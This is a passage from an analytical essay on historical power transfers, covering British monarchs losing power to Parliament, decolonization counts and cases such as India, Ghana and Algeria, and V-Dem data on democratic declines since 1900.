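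The Parliament Act of 1911, often treated as the end of the shift, took power from the House of Lords rather than the monarch. The Lords had rejected the government's budget in 1909. The act ended their power to block most bills outright, letting them delay bills about money for one month and most others for two years. George V had privately promised to create enough new peers to pass the act if necessary, and the Lords passed it by 131 votes to 114. By then, ministers could use the monarch's power to create peers against the Lords.

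*Democratic Parliamentary Monarchies* (2014) distinguishes three types of monarchy. In a ruling monarchy, the monarch can often form or end a government alone. In a constitutional monarchy, monarch and parliament need each other's support to do so. In a democratic parliamentary monarchy, only a freely elected parliament can. Britain was clearly still a constitutional monarchy in 1783 and had almost ceased to be one by 1835, although most adults could not vote until 1918.

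### What a count from 1600 takes in

This chronology leaves out the most violent events. Charles I and Parliament went to war in 1642, after each had claimed command of the militia. Parliament won, but its army had become a political power in its own right. In December 1648 soldiers barred from the chamber the members of the Commons who wanted to negotiate with the king, and in January 1649 the remaining members set up a court that condemned him to death. After his execution they abolished the monarchy. In 1653 the army's commander, Oliver Cromwell, marched troops into the Commons and closed it. Charles's son returned as Charles II in 1660 at the invitation of a new parliament. In 1688 his brother and successor, James II, lost the throne to an invading Dutch army.

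Whether Britain is a negative case therefore depends largely on the years counted.

| Years counted | Decisive events in that period | How the case comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 to 1911 | Civil war, the king's execution, the army's closure of Parliament, the invasion of 1688 | More than one seizure |
| 1660 to 1911 | The invasion of 1688 | Depends on how one reads 1688 |
| 1689 to 1911 | None that succeeded (risings in 1715 and 1745 to restore James's family failed) | Negative case |

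Starting in 1689 is suspicious because it is the first year after the last successful use of force, but there is a serious argument for it. An older generation of historians thought the Commons had been gaining on the Crown for decades before 1640, which would make the civil war the violent end of a gradual shift. From the 1970s, Conrad Russell and other historians argued that early Stuart parliaments were weak, met when the king chose, and were gaining very little. If Russell was right, the civil war, like Cortés's conquest, was a seizure with no gradual shift before it, and the long shift in Parliament's favour began later.

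But a case that begins in 1689 still depends on what came before. Every later monarch knew that Parliament's side had killed one king and driven out another, and members of Parliament knew how badly the 1650s had gone for them. The quiet shift after 1689 is therefore good evidence that a shift can stay peaceful after such a conflict, but weaker evidence about parties with no such history. Whichever start date researchers prefer, they have to fix the rule for choosing it before they look at how the cases ended.

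### A bargain or a revolution in 1688

The best-known account of 1688 as a constitutional settlement is Douglass North and Barry Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). They argue that a ruler who can seize his lenders' money has trouble borrowing, because lenders have little reason to trust his promise to repay. After 1688 the king needed Parliament's agreement to raise taxes, and many members of Parliament came from the classes that lent to the government. His promises became believable because he could no longer break them on his own. As evidence from capital markets, North and Weingast report that government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Some economic historians have replied that interest rates did not fall at once and that property had been fairly safe before 1688.

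The abstract of North and Weingast's *Constitutions and Commitment* explains the new institutions by the goals of "the winners", who wanted secure property and an end to confiscation. According to a set of study notes, *North & Weingast (1989)* (2016), the Crown's opponents forced the changes on it, often violently. The settlement held partly because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove another king. People often cite North and Weingast's article for the calm that followed, but it does not claim that the king gave up his powers willingly and is a poor source for that view.

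In *1688* (2009), the historian Steve Pincus rejects the calm picture and describes a "surprisingly violent" contest between two visions of the modern state. According to Mark Knights's review in Reviews in History, Pincus argues that James II was building a centralised Catholic state on the French model. In his account, a popular movement, not just a few aristocrats or the Dutch, rejected this in favour of an Anglo-Dutch programme of consent, toleration and trade, which had won by the mid-1690s. Pincus therefore places 1688 among the great modern revolutions. A notice from the Institute of Historical Research, *1688 the first modern revolution* (2010), calls the book well worth reading but suggests that he tries "perhaps too hard" to group 1688 with 1789 and 1917.

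The amount of violence depends on which parts of the British Isles an account includes. There was little fighting in England, because many of James's officers deserted and he fled to France. In Ireland the war lasted until 1691 and killed many thousands of people, and there was fighting in Scotland too. An account that covers only Westminster will make the events look more like a bargain.

Under the definitions used for counting, the classification depends on whether the losing side consented, and James did not. He fled, and a parliament that met while Dutch troops held London declared that he had abdicated. That parliament then struck a bargain with William. North and Weingast mostly describe this bargain, and Pincus the contest that made it possible, so both accounts can be largely right.

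It is also hard to count 1688 as the seizure that ended Parliament's slow rise, because James was the one gaining power in the 1680s. He had a larger army than his brother had, a good income, and agents working to pack the next parliament. If Pincus is right about James's plans, a gradual shift towards royal power was under way, and its opponents used force to stop it. The revolution of 1688 would then be a decisive event in which the side losing power struck first, and it would fit neither a list of seizures nor a list of peaceful endings.

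### Whether later concessions were free

Monarchs after 1689 gave up power without a war, but this alone does not show that they were free to refuse. The most closely studied concession is the Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats to growing industrial towns and raised the number of voters from roughly 500,000 to about 800,000. The act mainly shifted power from the landed families who dominated both houses to a wider public, but it involved the king because the Lords blocked the bill and only he could create enough new peers to pass it. In May 1832 William IV refused to create them. The government resigned, protest meetings spread, reformers urged people to withdraw gold from the Bank of England, and the Duke of Wellington failed to form a government. The king then agreed to create the peers, but the Lords let the bill through before he had to.

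Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites made such reforms because they feared revolution. In their view, handing out money would not have been enough. Protesters are a threat only while they are organised and angry, and they know the elite can break its promises once the threat has passed. The vote lets them defend their gains later, which makes the promise of better treatment believable. The argument has the same structure as North and Weingast's account of royal debt, with the public in the place of the lenders.

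In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested whether the threat of revolution helped bring about the 1832 Reform Act. They used the Swing riots, in which farm labourers broke threshing machines and burned hayricks between the general elections of 1830 and 1831. For each of 244 English constituencies, they compared the number of riots within 10 kilometres with the share of seats that pro-reform politicians won in 1831. Constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect reformers. An earlier working paper by Aidt and Franck reached a similar conclusion by comparing constituencies with themselves over time, to rule out the possibility that riots simply happened in places that already favoured reform.

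The voters whom the riots moved may have feared a revolution, or they may have decided that the labourers had a point or that the old system governed badly. Some direct evidence of fear comes from an 1830 letter, quoted by Aidt and Franck, in which the Lord Lieutenant of Kent described the rioters as people "who wish Revolution in England". Aidt and Franck also note that most political newspapers supported reform and that none seems to have supported a revolution.

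Aidt and Franck found something different when they studied members of Parliament. Their 2019 paper, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, examines the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part. So did self-interest, since members from counties due to gain seats were more likely to vote yes. Unrest in towns had some influence and unrest in the countryside had none. These findings suggest that orderly pressure contributed much to the result, but with a margin of one vote, even a weak influence such as urban unrest could have been decisive.

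Studies of several countries also point to fear. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, by Aidt and Peter Jensen, covers suffrage reform in Europe from 1820 to 1938. It measures the threat in each country by revolutionary events in its neighbours, because a country's own unrest may be a result of reform politics instead of a cause. It finds strong support for the theory that the threat of revolution drives reform. But news of a revolution next door also spreads ideas, so a reform that follows it may come from persuasion as much as from alarm. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a column on this work by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, points to reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands after 1848.

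The economist Roger Congleton takes the opposite view in *Perfecting Parliament* (2011), where he treats constitutional change as a trade. Most European governments combined a king and a council or parliament, and each held something the other wanted. A king short of money could give up some say over policy in return for taxes, and both sides would be better off. As industry and commerce grew and liberal ideas spread, new groups had more to offer and the old ones had more reason to bargain with them. Hundreds of small exchanges, mostly between about 1825 and 1925, produced parliamentary democracy. Congleton thinks lasting democratisation was typically peaceful and took place through institutions that already allowed bargaining.

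His best point against the revolutionary theory is that many protests achieved nothing. The column on the website Democratic Audit itself quotes the objection that in most cases there were large demonstrations that "failed to produce obvious reform". British history has several examples. In 1819 cavalry rode into a reform meeting in Manchester and killed at least fifteen people, and the government responded with tighter laws on meetings and the press. The Chartists, a working-class movement for the vote, delivered petitions in 1839, 1842 and 1848, the second with more than three million signatures, and the Commons rejected them all. A fair count has to start from the unrest rather than the reforms, as with Geddes's test of lost wars and revolutions. Aidt and Franck do this, though only within one country and one election.

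Congleton himself selects on the outcome, since his detailed histories cover six countries that all became democracies. The Reform Act seems to have involved both fear and bargaining. William IV was bargaining in May 1832, and the run on the Bank was one of the pressures on him. The act counts as a negotiated transfer under the definitions used here, since a background threat doesn't turn an agreement into a seizure. But it provides little evidence that the losing side would have conceded without the threat.

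Ginsburg, Rodriguez and Weingast offer a simple model of when a slow loss of power stays peaceful. A monarch and a group of leading subjects divide a prize worth 1. If they fight, the monarch wins everything with probability p, and each side loses c. The monarch prefers a deal that gives him at least p − c, and the subjects prefer one that gives him at most p + c. Suppose p is 0.6 and c is 0.1. Any share for the monarch between 0.5 and 0.7 then keeps the peace. If p later falls to 0.3 and both sides know it, the range shifts to between 0.2 and 0.4, and they can agree on a smaller share for the monarch without fighting.

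The danger comes when the two sides disagree about how far power has moved. If the monarch still thinks p is 0.6 while his subjects think it is 0.3, he will accept no less than 0.5 and they will offer no more than 0.4, so they fight. Charles I and his opponents in 1642 fit this fairly well, since each side expected to win quickly. The model also suggests why elections and votes in the Commons helped prevent fighting after 1689. William IV misjudged his strength in 1834, but he learned his mistake from a few months of parliamentary defeats, with little harm. A declining ruler may also fight early because he doesn't trust the other side to treat him well once he is weak, but Ginsburg and colleagues do not model this.

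### Other European monarchies

Britain alone can't show how common its path was. *Why Monarchy?* (Gerring, Wig and colleagues, 2021) presents the largest published dataset on monarchies, and a longer version of the paper sets out the coding. The dataset covers 681 states, in Europe from 1100 and everywhere from 1700. It counts a state as a monarchy only if a hereditary ruler has more political influence than anyone else in it, so today's Britain and Sweden are not monarchies. Europe had roughly sixty monarchies in the High Middle Ages and only a handful by 1920. Republics outnumbered monarchies worldwide from 1910.

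These figures can't supply a base rate, because the index changes from monarchy to republic in the same way whether a king slowly becomes a figurehead or a crowd storms his palace. The tests of stability have the same limitation, because they count any substantial change in the rules about who makes policy as a breakdown, which can include an agreed reform. From 1800 to 1920, after allowing for income, population and other differences, the odds of a breakdown were about 42 per cent lower for monarchies than for republics, and from 1920 to 2006 they were about 54 per cent higher.

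*Parliamentarism Often Emerged Only After World War II, New Measure Finds* describes better material for a count, collected by the political scientist Simon Davidsson. It covers every change of government, and every visible attempt by a parliament or head of state to force one, in eleven West European countries since their national parliaments began. Davidsson used it to estimate, for each year, how likely a government was to fall without the head of state's involvement. The shift to parliamentary control was slower than the textbooks suggest. That control was secure before 1900 only in Britain, the Netherlands and France's Third Republic. Davidsson dates it to the 1920s in Denmark instead of the 1900s, and to the 1950s in Belgium instead of the 1840s. Monarchs in both countries had kept pushing out governments that had a majority in parliament.

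Davidsson's eleven countries are a useful list because he did not choose them for how the monarchy ended. He was not studying how monarchs lost power, so that information comes from standard histories.

| Country, and start of Davidsson's data | How the monarch lost control of government |
|---|---|
| Britain, 1721 | Step by step |
| Netherlands, 1814 | Step by step, after the king accepted a new constitution during the revolutions of 1848 |
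| Denmark, 1848 | Step by step; in 1920 the king dismissed a government and backed down when unions threatened a general strike |
| Belgium, 1831 | Step by step; Leopold III gave up the throne in 1951 after deadly unrest over his wartime conduct |
| Norway, 1814 | Step by step, until parliament ended the union with Sweden in 1905 and chose a new king |
| Sweden, 1720 | The king took power back from parliament in a coup in 1772, officers deposed his son in 1809, and later kings lost power step by step |
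| France, 1788 | Revolution in 1792; later monarchies fell in 1830, 1848 and 1870 |
| Finland, 1863 | The Russian Revolution removed the tsar, who was also Finland's ruler |
| Austria, 1861, and Germany, 1871 | Defeat in war and revolution in 1918 |
| Italy, 1848 | Dictatorship, defeat in war and a referendum in 1946 |

Six of the eleven countries still have a monarch. In Finland, Austria, Germany and Italy, war or a revolution elsewhere cut short the contest between monarch and parliament, so these are best treated as censored cases, though Germany's revolution was partly domestic. In the other seven, the contest was not cut short. France had a clear seizure, and Sweden had one in 1809 if the officers count as acting for parliament's side. That makes one or two seizures in seven countries, or two or three if Britain's record began in 1600 instead of 1721.

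Seven cases are too few for a precise figure, and the list probably overrepresents peaceful endings. Davidsson left out countries whose parliaments had long interruptions, and interruptions are common where rulers or generals settle disputes by force. Portugal, where a revolution ended the monarchy in 1910, is missing, as are Spain and Russia. Still, the list doesn't support the idea that kings usually lost their power to parliaments all at once.

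A gradual shift of power can also end abruptly in favour of the side that was losing, and such cases are easy to miss when looking only for seizures by the rising party. The Swedish parliament had dominated the government for half a century when Gustav III used the army to take back much of its power in the coup of 1772. A gradual shift may also have ended this way in England in 1688.

### What the Crown kept

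By giving way to Parliament, British monarchs kept the throne, the palaces, a public income, and a formal part in every law and change of government, much of which they could have lost by fighting. *Why Monarchies Still Reign* (2023) makes this a general explanation. It argues that monarchies are as likely as other autocracies to fall, but less likely to be overthrown by revolutionary protest, because a monarch can allow democracy and still reign. A dictator or ruling party that allows democracy has no comparable position to keep.

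The authority to make war, sign treaties and appoint officials also still belongs to the Crown in law, but ministers use it, often without needing Parliament's consent. Much of the power the monarch lost went to the prime minister and cabinet, who usually control the Commons through their party.

The monarch kept a little discretion long after 1834 and 1911. In 1963, Elizabeth II appointed Alec Douglas-Home as prime minister on the advice of his predecessor, because the Conservative Party had no procedure for electing a leader. In 1975 her representative in Australia, Governor-General John Kerr, dismissed a prime minister who had a majority in the lower house. The government he installed won the next election.

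## Decolonization, negotiated and fought

Decolonization is the other standard example of a peaceful shift of power. The European empires in Asia and Africa largely disappeared within thirty years of 1945, as European History Online (2014) notes, and many of their colonies became independent by agreement. Historians disagree about how peaceful this was. Szostak writes in *Unprecedented Development* that it often happened "reasonably peacefully", which he considers almost unheard of for declining empires. Jansen and Osterhammel (2017) judge in *Decolonization* that it was violent on the whole.

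Decolonization can reasonably be described as peaceful or as violent, depending on whether we count territories or people. Most territories became independent without a war against their rulers, but several of the largest populations went through mass killing. Counting territories gives Gabon, with about half a million people, the same weight as British India, with about 400 million.

### How many colonies fought

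*The ICOW Colonial History Data Set*, by the political scientist Paul Hensel, is part of the Issue Correlates of War project and covers every state that belonged to the international system between 1816 and 2018. It records who ruled each one before independence, whether as a colony, a mandate or part of another state. Hensel codes independence as violent if it came through an armed revolt or through armed conflict between the ruler and another state. He therefore codes the independence of both Koreas as violent, because Japan lost Korea by losing the Second World War.

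*Online Appendix for Liberation Wars as Critical Junctures* (2021), which accompanies a study of inequality, applies Hensel's coding to 79 former colonies and counts 22 of them (28 per cent) as having become independent violently. Its narrower measure counts only the nine (11 per cent) that became independent through a war with their colonial ruler. Most of the gap probably comes from colonies like Korea, which changed hands in a war between other countries, and from revolts that were too small for the standard lists of wars or did not bring about independence.

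The lists differ in which wars they count. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars* uses a common threshold of at least 1,000 deaths over the whole conflict. The inequality study accepts wars from either of two lists, one with a lower threshold, and adds Haiti's revolution of 1791 to 1804, which is on neither. It describes eight wars led by colonized people that also brought radical social change. Only four of these, in Algeria, Angola, Mozambique and Vietnam, appear under the country's own name in the stricter list.

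Nine wars is probably too low a count. The United States and Indonesia, both on the study's list of colonies, each fought one, which would bring the eight wars to ten. The 79 cases also leave out nearly all of Latin America. The same list has 17 former Spanish colonies there, and about ten of them fought for independence. Adding all 17 would raise the share that fought a war from 11 to about 20 per cent.

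Ziltener, Künzler and Walter (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Colonialism*, examined how 83 African and Asian countries took over their civil service, courts and security forces. They coded 52 handovers as very gradual or not applicable, 16 as short but without conflict, and 15 as quick and disorderly. Seven of the 83 countries were never formal colonies. If all seven are among the 52, 45 of the 76 formal colonies, or 59 per cent, had a very gradual handover. In Malaysia, 44.5 per cent of civil servants were still British just after independence, while in Burma all the British officials left at once.

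| What the researchers counted | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independence through armed revolt or another state's war with the ruler (Hensel's coding) | 79 | 28% |
| Independence through a war with the ruler (*Online Appendix for Liberation Wars as Critical Junctures*) | 79 | 11% |
| Quick and disorderly transfer of administration (Ziltener and colleagues) | 83 | 18% |

*Letting go without a fight* (Goldsmith and He, 2008) examines what made war between an empire and its colony more likely between 1900 and 1994, a period that leaves out the American, Haitian and Latin American wars of independence. Its results are comparisons of risk, so they cannot be set beside the percentages in the table. Democratic empires were significantly less likely to fight, and the main reason seems to have been legal and institutional limits on the executive, not public opinion. The colony's own level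 of democracy made no significant difference.

None of these researchers counted seizures, and violence is a poor proxy for them. In 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, carried out a peaceful seizure by declaring independence without Britain's consent. The inequality study dates Zimbabwe's independence to 1965, so the case ends before most of the guerrilla war that led to majority rule in 1980.

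The opposite problem arises when a colony fights early, loses, and leaves peacefully later. The United States handed over the Philippines by agreement in 1946. But the University of Zurich's *Level of Colonial Violence (VIOL)*, a coding note for the data that Ziltener and colleagues use, describes a war of resistance there from 1899 to 1907 against 126,000 American troops, in which about 20,000 Philippine soldiers died. A list of independent states also omits colonies that never became independent, such as Bermuda, whose voters rejected independence in 1995, and Western Sahara, most of which Morocco took after Spain left.

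Somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent of colonies outside Latin America became independent without a war against their rulers. The full set of colonies is a better sample than a list of famous cases, but it includes some where power had been shifting for decades and others where it had hardly moved.

### Canada and the Gold Coast

Canada's independence has no agreed date. Armed rebellions against the colonial governments failed in 1837 and 1838, but by 1848 Britain had begun to let those governments answer to elected assemblies. In 1867 the British Parliament joined three colonies into a self-governing dominion. Britain still ran Canada's foreign policy, and when Britain went to war in 1914, Canada was automatically at war too.

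The Statute of Westminster of 1931 barred the British Parliament from making laws for Canada unless Canada asked. Canada asked Britain to keep the power to amend the Canadian constitution, because the federal government and the provinces could not agree on how to amend it themselves. The Canada Act of 1982 finally ended Britain's role, over Quebec's objections, and by then Britain had no wish to use the power.

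No single event in this sequence was decisive, and Canada from 1848 is one of the clearest cases of a gradual shift of power without a seizure. But the shift was from London to settlers, most of them of British or French descent. When Métis and Cree fighters on the prairies took up arms against the new dominion in 1885, it sent troops and defeated them. A peaceful shift between two parties can happen at the same time as a forcible one at the expense of a third.

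The Gold Coast, in West Africa, moved much faster. In February 1948 police in Accra shot dead three former soldiers who were marching with a petition, and more than twenty other people died in the riots that followed. Britain responded by appointing a committee of Africans to plan a new constitution. Kwame Nkrumah, who wanted self-government at once, founded his own party in 1949 and led a campaign of strikes and boycotts, for which the authorities jailed him. His party then won 34 of the 38 seats open to popular vote in the 1951 election.

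The governor, Charles Arden-Clarke, let Nkrumah out of prison and invited him to lead the government's business in the assembly. This was probably the decisive event, since locking him up again would have been very difficult. It was not a seizure, because Britain had written the rules of the election and chose to accept the result. Britain still insisted on another election in 1956, when a movement based in Ashanti wanted a federal state. Nkrumah won again, and the colony became independent as Ghana on 6 March 1957. The army and police overthrew him in 1966, but they seized power from the government of independent Ghana, not from Britain.

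Colonial rulers often planned reforms like these. *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, explains that they could imagine keeping profitable interests in Asia and Africa without the expense of governing. According to Jansen and Osterhammel, the rulers hoped to pick trustworthy successors and spread the transfer over decades, but this rarely worked out. In the Gold Coast, the transfer took nine years from the riots.

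### India in 1947

Britain gave Indians a growing share in government through laws passed in 1909, 1919 and 1935. The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, won control of most provinces in the elections of 1937. In 1942 it demanded that Britain leave at once. Britain arrested its leaders and used troops to crush the revolt that followed, but it had already promised self-government after the Second World War.

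By 1946 Britain was much weaker. Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February, and in August several thousand people died in fighting between Hindus and Muslims in Calcutta. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, drew up plans for a British withdrawal by the spring of 1948 because he doubted his administration could keep control much longer. In June 1947 his successor, Lord Mountbatten, announced that the country would be divided into India and Pakistan. He set the handover for 15 August, about ten weeks away.

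Between several hundred thousand and two million people died in the violence around the partition of India, and Jansen and Osterhammel put the number of refugees and expellees at about 15 million. The killers and victims were mostly Hindus, Muslims and Sikhs, and few of the dead were British. Under Hensel's rule, this violence would not make India's independence violent, because it was neither an armed revolt against Britain nor a war between Britain and another state.

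India is the best evidence that a negotiated transfer of power is not necessarily safe. Britain's withdrawal in the summer of 1947 was decisive, but it was negotiated, since Britain, the losing party, had agreed to go. Britain had so little control left that it is hard to say whether it consented freely. In September 1948 the new Indian government carried out a seizure of its own, when its army took over Hyderabad, a princely state whose ruler had refused to join India.

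### Algeria, 1954 to 1962

France began conquering Algeria in 1830, and by the 1950s about a million Europeans lived there among some nine million Muslims. *Europe, the War, and the Colonial World* describes Algeria as France's one substantial settler territory and constitutionally part of mainland France. *Identifying Cases of Colonial Wars* limits the term to combat outside a state's borders, so the Algerian war counts only if one rejects the French government's position that Algeria was part of France.

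Power had not been shifting to Algerian Muslims as it did to Africans in the Gold Coast. A 1947 law created an assembly with 60 seats each for the settlers and the far larger Muslim population, and officials rigged its elections. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its attacks on 1 November 1954. France sent more than 400,000 troops, and by 1960 they had badly weakened the FLN's forces inside Algeria.

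France lost the war politically. In May 1958 settlers and army officers in Algiers, who feared that Paris would negotiate, took over the government offices and threatened to land troops in France. Parliament brought Charles de Gaulle back to power, and he replaced the constitution. The next year he offered Algerians a vote on their future. In April 1961 four generals attempted a coup in Algiers to stop him, but it collapsed within days when most of the army stayed loyal. France and the FLN signed an agreement at Évian in March 1962, and Algerians voted almost unanimously for independence on 1 July. The war had killed hundreds of thousands of people, and most of the settlers fled that year.

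Algeria is best counted as a seizure, because France agreed to leave only after more than seven years of fighting. But it fits the definition badly, since the war was long and France signed while its army still had the upper hand. It is even harder to find a gradual power shift before 1954, so Algeria, like the conquests of Cortés, is weak evidence about how gradual shifts end. In May 1958, a side that was losing its position tried to reverse the trend by force, and the attempt brought down a government that had not been part of the quarrel between settlers and Algerians.

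Comparing Algeria with Ghana suggests that a ruler's willingness to give up power often causes both the gradual shift and the peaceful ending. Ziltener and colleagues remark that a planned handover of administration is impossible during a war of independence, so if gradual handovers turn out to be peaceful, part of the reason is that peace allowed them to be gradual.

### French Africa in 1960

Fourteen African colonies left French rule in 1960, which makes them a large block in any count of peaceful endings. But they may not be fourteen separate pieces of evidence, because France was fighting in Algeria and might have settled with the others to avoid more wars. In that case, the Algerian war helped cause the peaceful endings elsewhere.

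The timing of France's concessions is consistent with wars in some colonies hastening negotiated change in others. France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in May 1954, and the Algerian war began that November. In March 1956 France recognized the independence of Morocco and Tunisia, which allowed it to concentrate on Algeria. In June it passed a law giving its territories south of the Sahara universal suffrage and elected governments. Gaston Defferre, the minister responsible, had urged parliament to act before events forced it to.

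But other factors were also at work. Ghana, which borders three of the fourteen, became independent in 1957. Britain was leaving its African colonies at a similar pace without a war comparable to Algeria's. The United Nations, which supervised French rule in Togo and Cameroon, was pressing for an independence date. Many African leaders also wanted to stay close to France. In a referendum in September 1958, de Gaulle offered the territories membership of a French-led community or immediate independence, and only Guinea chose independence. According to Ziltener and colleagues, France punished Guinea by withdrawing its officials and cutting off aid and trade, which suggests that it was not desperate to be rid of its colonies. Within two years the rest had also asked for independence, and France granted it with its aid and military agreements in place.

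The Algerian war probably sped this up, but the dates don't let us separate its effect from the others. French Africa wasn't wholly peaceful either. French troops fought an armed nationalist movement in Cameroon from the mid-1950s. They had also crushed an uprising in Madagascar in 1947, killing thousands of people and perhaps tens of thousands.

Portugal provides a clearer test. It was a dictatorship until 1974, and when war broke out in Angola in 1961 it did not settle with its other colonies. Wars followed in Guinea-Bissau in 1963 and Mozambique in 1964. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that all three wars ended only after a military coup in Portugal. The officers who carried it out were tired of the wars, and their new government gave up the whole African empire. Cape Verde and São Tomé and Príncipe, where there had been no war, became independent peacefully in 1975,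 but this depended heavily on the wars in the other colonies. One colony's war can therefore lead to a settlement in another, though in Portugal's case this happened only after the regime changed.

If all fourteen French colonies are among the 79 cases and coded as peaceful, counting them as one case raises the violent share from 28 to 33 per cent, by a rough calculation. Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia are linked in the same way, as are Portugal's three wars, and merging each of these groups too brings the share back to 29 per cent. Linked cases therefore hardly change the estimate here, but they make it less certain, because it now rests on 62 cases, many of which are also linked. Samples of any kind of power shift need a statistical method that accounts for such links.

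### Agreements made under threat

A negotiated ending can depend on what would have happened without one. The historian Dane Kennedy observes that former imperial states and post-colonial governments have both promoted a "selective and sanitized version" of decolonization. Britain's official story of an orderly gift of freedom leaves out the Accra riots, the naval mutiny, and the wars Britain was fighting against insurgents in Malaya and Kenya in the 1950s while negotiating with Nkrumah.

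As with the British Reform Act of 1832, an agreement reached under threat still counts as an agreement rather than a seizure, but the threat changes what we can infer from it. If Britain left India because it could no longer hold it, the case is evidence that a losing party will sometimes recognize its position in time, but not that the gaining party would have waited if Britain had refused.

Threats were not always necessary. In January 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from the Persian Gulf by the end of 1971, mainly to save money. The rulers of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, who were supposed to gain power, offered to pay for British troops to stay, but Britain declined. Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became independent in 1971 without fighting for it. These cases count as peaceful endings, but they are poor examples of one party gaining at another's expense,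 because the party that gained did not want the change.

A critic could therefore exclude both the colonies where nobody was pushing for power and those where the push amounted to a threat. That would leave colonies like the Gold Coast, where a movement without an army sought power through strikes and elections. There were many of these, especially among British colonies, but none of the counts lists them separately, so their number is unknown.

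### What the imperial powers stood to lose

In nearly all these cases the losing party was an empire with a home country elsewhere. Nkrumah's party could take over the Gold Coast but not Britain, so nobody in London had to fear a takeover at home. Britain lost the colony but kept its own territory, parliament and army, and much of the trade. Szostak adds that the colonial powers had come to doubt that having colonies was worthwhile or right, and that democratic institutions turned those doubts into policy.

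Goldsmith and He's results on power are consistent with this. An empire in decline, which can save money by leaving, was less likely to go to war with its colonies. War was more likely when a colony was nearly as powerful as the empire. Each side then has more reason to think it would win, and in the bargaining model of Ginsburg and colleagues, that leads to a fight.

The Algerian war ended France's Fourth Republic, and the wars in Portugal's African colonies brought down its dictatorship, but the new governments were still French and Portuguese. The Aztec and Inca rulers, by contrast, lost their states to outsiders, and the Roman Senate had nowhere else to govern after Actium. Conceding early is a much better choice for a party that will still have its own country afterwards.

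Settlers had much more to lose from decolonization than other parties did. *Ways of the World with Sources* links armed struggle to intransigent colonial rule, particularly in the settler colonies and the Portuguese territories. Ziltener and colleagues find that violence during decolonization was associated with plantation economies, where Europeans often owned the land, and not with the form of political rule. Algeria, Kenya, Rhodesia, Angola and Mozambique all had large settler communities, and all had wars.

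But settlers explain only some of the wars, since few Europeans lived in Vietnam. And white South Africans, most of whom had no other country to go to, negotiated their way out of power between 1990 and 1994. More than 10,000 people died in political violence during those years, but the two main sides reached an agreement that protected property and, for a time, guaranteed the old governing party seats in the cabinet and civil servants their jobs. When the losing party has nowhere to retreat to, South Africa and the settler wars are closer precedents than Canada or the Gold Coast, but there are far fewer such cases.

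## Counting democratic declines since 1900

Political scientists have a less biased list of gradual power shifts for democracies than anyone has for kings or colonies. When an elected government puts pressure on courts, newspapers and election officials, power moves over several years from voters and rival parties to the people in office. Researchers define autocratization as a sustained and substantial loss of democratic qualities. Some of these declines end in dictatorship, while in others the government loses an election and the country recovers.

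*Episodes of regime transformation* (Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, 2023) includes a dataset for 1900 to 2019 that covers both democracies that declined and collapsed and democracies that declined and recovered. Many earlier studies had compared the democracies that collapsed with all the others, which grouped those that recovered from a decline with those that never declined. Maerz and colleagues wanted to include the recoveries, or "near misses", which lists of famous seizures leave out.

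### How a country gets on the list

The scores come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,000 country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a country has free and fair elections, universal suffrage, and freedom of speech and association.

A decline starts in a year when the index falls by at least 0.01, and the dataset includes it only if the total fall is at least 0.10. The decline is over when the index goes five years without another fall of 0.01, rises by 0.03 or more in one year, or rises by 0.10 over five years. Its final year is the last one in which the index fell by at least 0.01.

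Suppose a country starts at 0.70 and its next six scores are 0.68, 0.66, 0.66, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.62. The total fall is 0.12, which is enough for the country to enter the dataset. The rise of 0.04 in the sixth year ends the decline after five years. If the recovery had come a year earlier, from 0.61, the total fall would have been 0.09 and the country would not be in the dataset.

Under the dataset's rules, a democracy breaks down when it drops below a minimum standard for free and competitive elections and then stops holding multiparty elections, holds one that is not free and fair, or stays below the standard for five years. A country that returns to the standard before any of these happens counts as having survived. The dataset selects cases by how far the index fell, regardless of who held power afterwards, so it can include declines under a president who lost the next election and under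 a general who abolished elections.

### What happened to the declines

Of the 253 declines in the dataset, 157 began in autocracies and 96 in democracies. By 2019, 84 of those 96 had a known outcome. Democracy broke down in 65 of them (77 per cent) and survived in 19. Eleven of the other twelve were still under way, including those in the United States and India, and the German occupation of Austria cut the twelfth short. Breakdowns would make up 68 per cent of the 96 if democracy had survived in all twelve, and 80 per cent if it had survived in none.

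These cases strongly support the fear of gradual decline. Nobody chose them for their endings, and about three in four ended in breakdown. By comparison, there were one or two seizures among the seven European monarchies whose contest with parliament ran its course. After 51 of the 65 breakdowns, the country became even less democratic.

Gradual shifts from autocracy towards democracy ended differently. Of 371 autocracies that loosened control and whose outcome is known, only 145 (39 per cent) became democracies. In 123 the reforms were reversed within one to five years, 87 stabilised as autocracies that hold flawed elections, and 16 came close to democracy and then slipped back. The side that already controlled the state seems to have had the advantage, whether it was a dictator losing power or an elected government gaining it.

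The count of 65 breakdowns depends on how V-Dem separates democracies from autocracies. Maerz and colleagues compared their cases with three other datasets. The closest match was Polity, a long-running index of political regimes, which records a breakdown in only 30 of the 65 cases. Another dataset, by Boix, Miller and Rosato, records one in 26, and 35 of its breakdowns are in countries that V-Dem already classified as autocracies. Part of the gap exists because these datasets end earlier. The rest suggests that researchers agree more readily that a country was in trouble than that it was a democracy beforehand.

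### Breakdowns without a slow shift, and slow shifts without a seizure

Some of the breakdowns were seizures with hardly any gradual shift before them. In Argentina the index fell from 0.5 in 1930 to 0.11 in 1931, almost four times the fall needed to enter the dataset, because General José Félix Uriburu overthrew the elected government. V-Dem's data also include the Netherlands from 1940, where democracy ended because Germany invaded.

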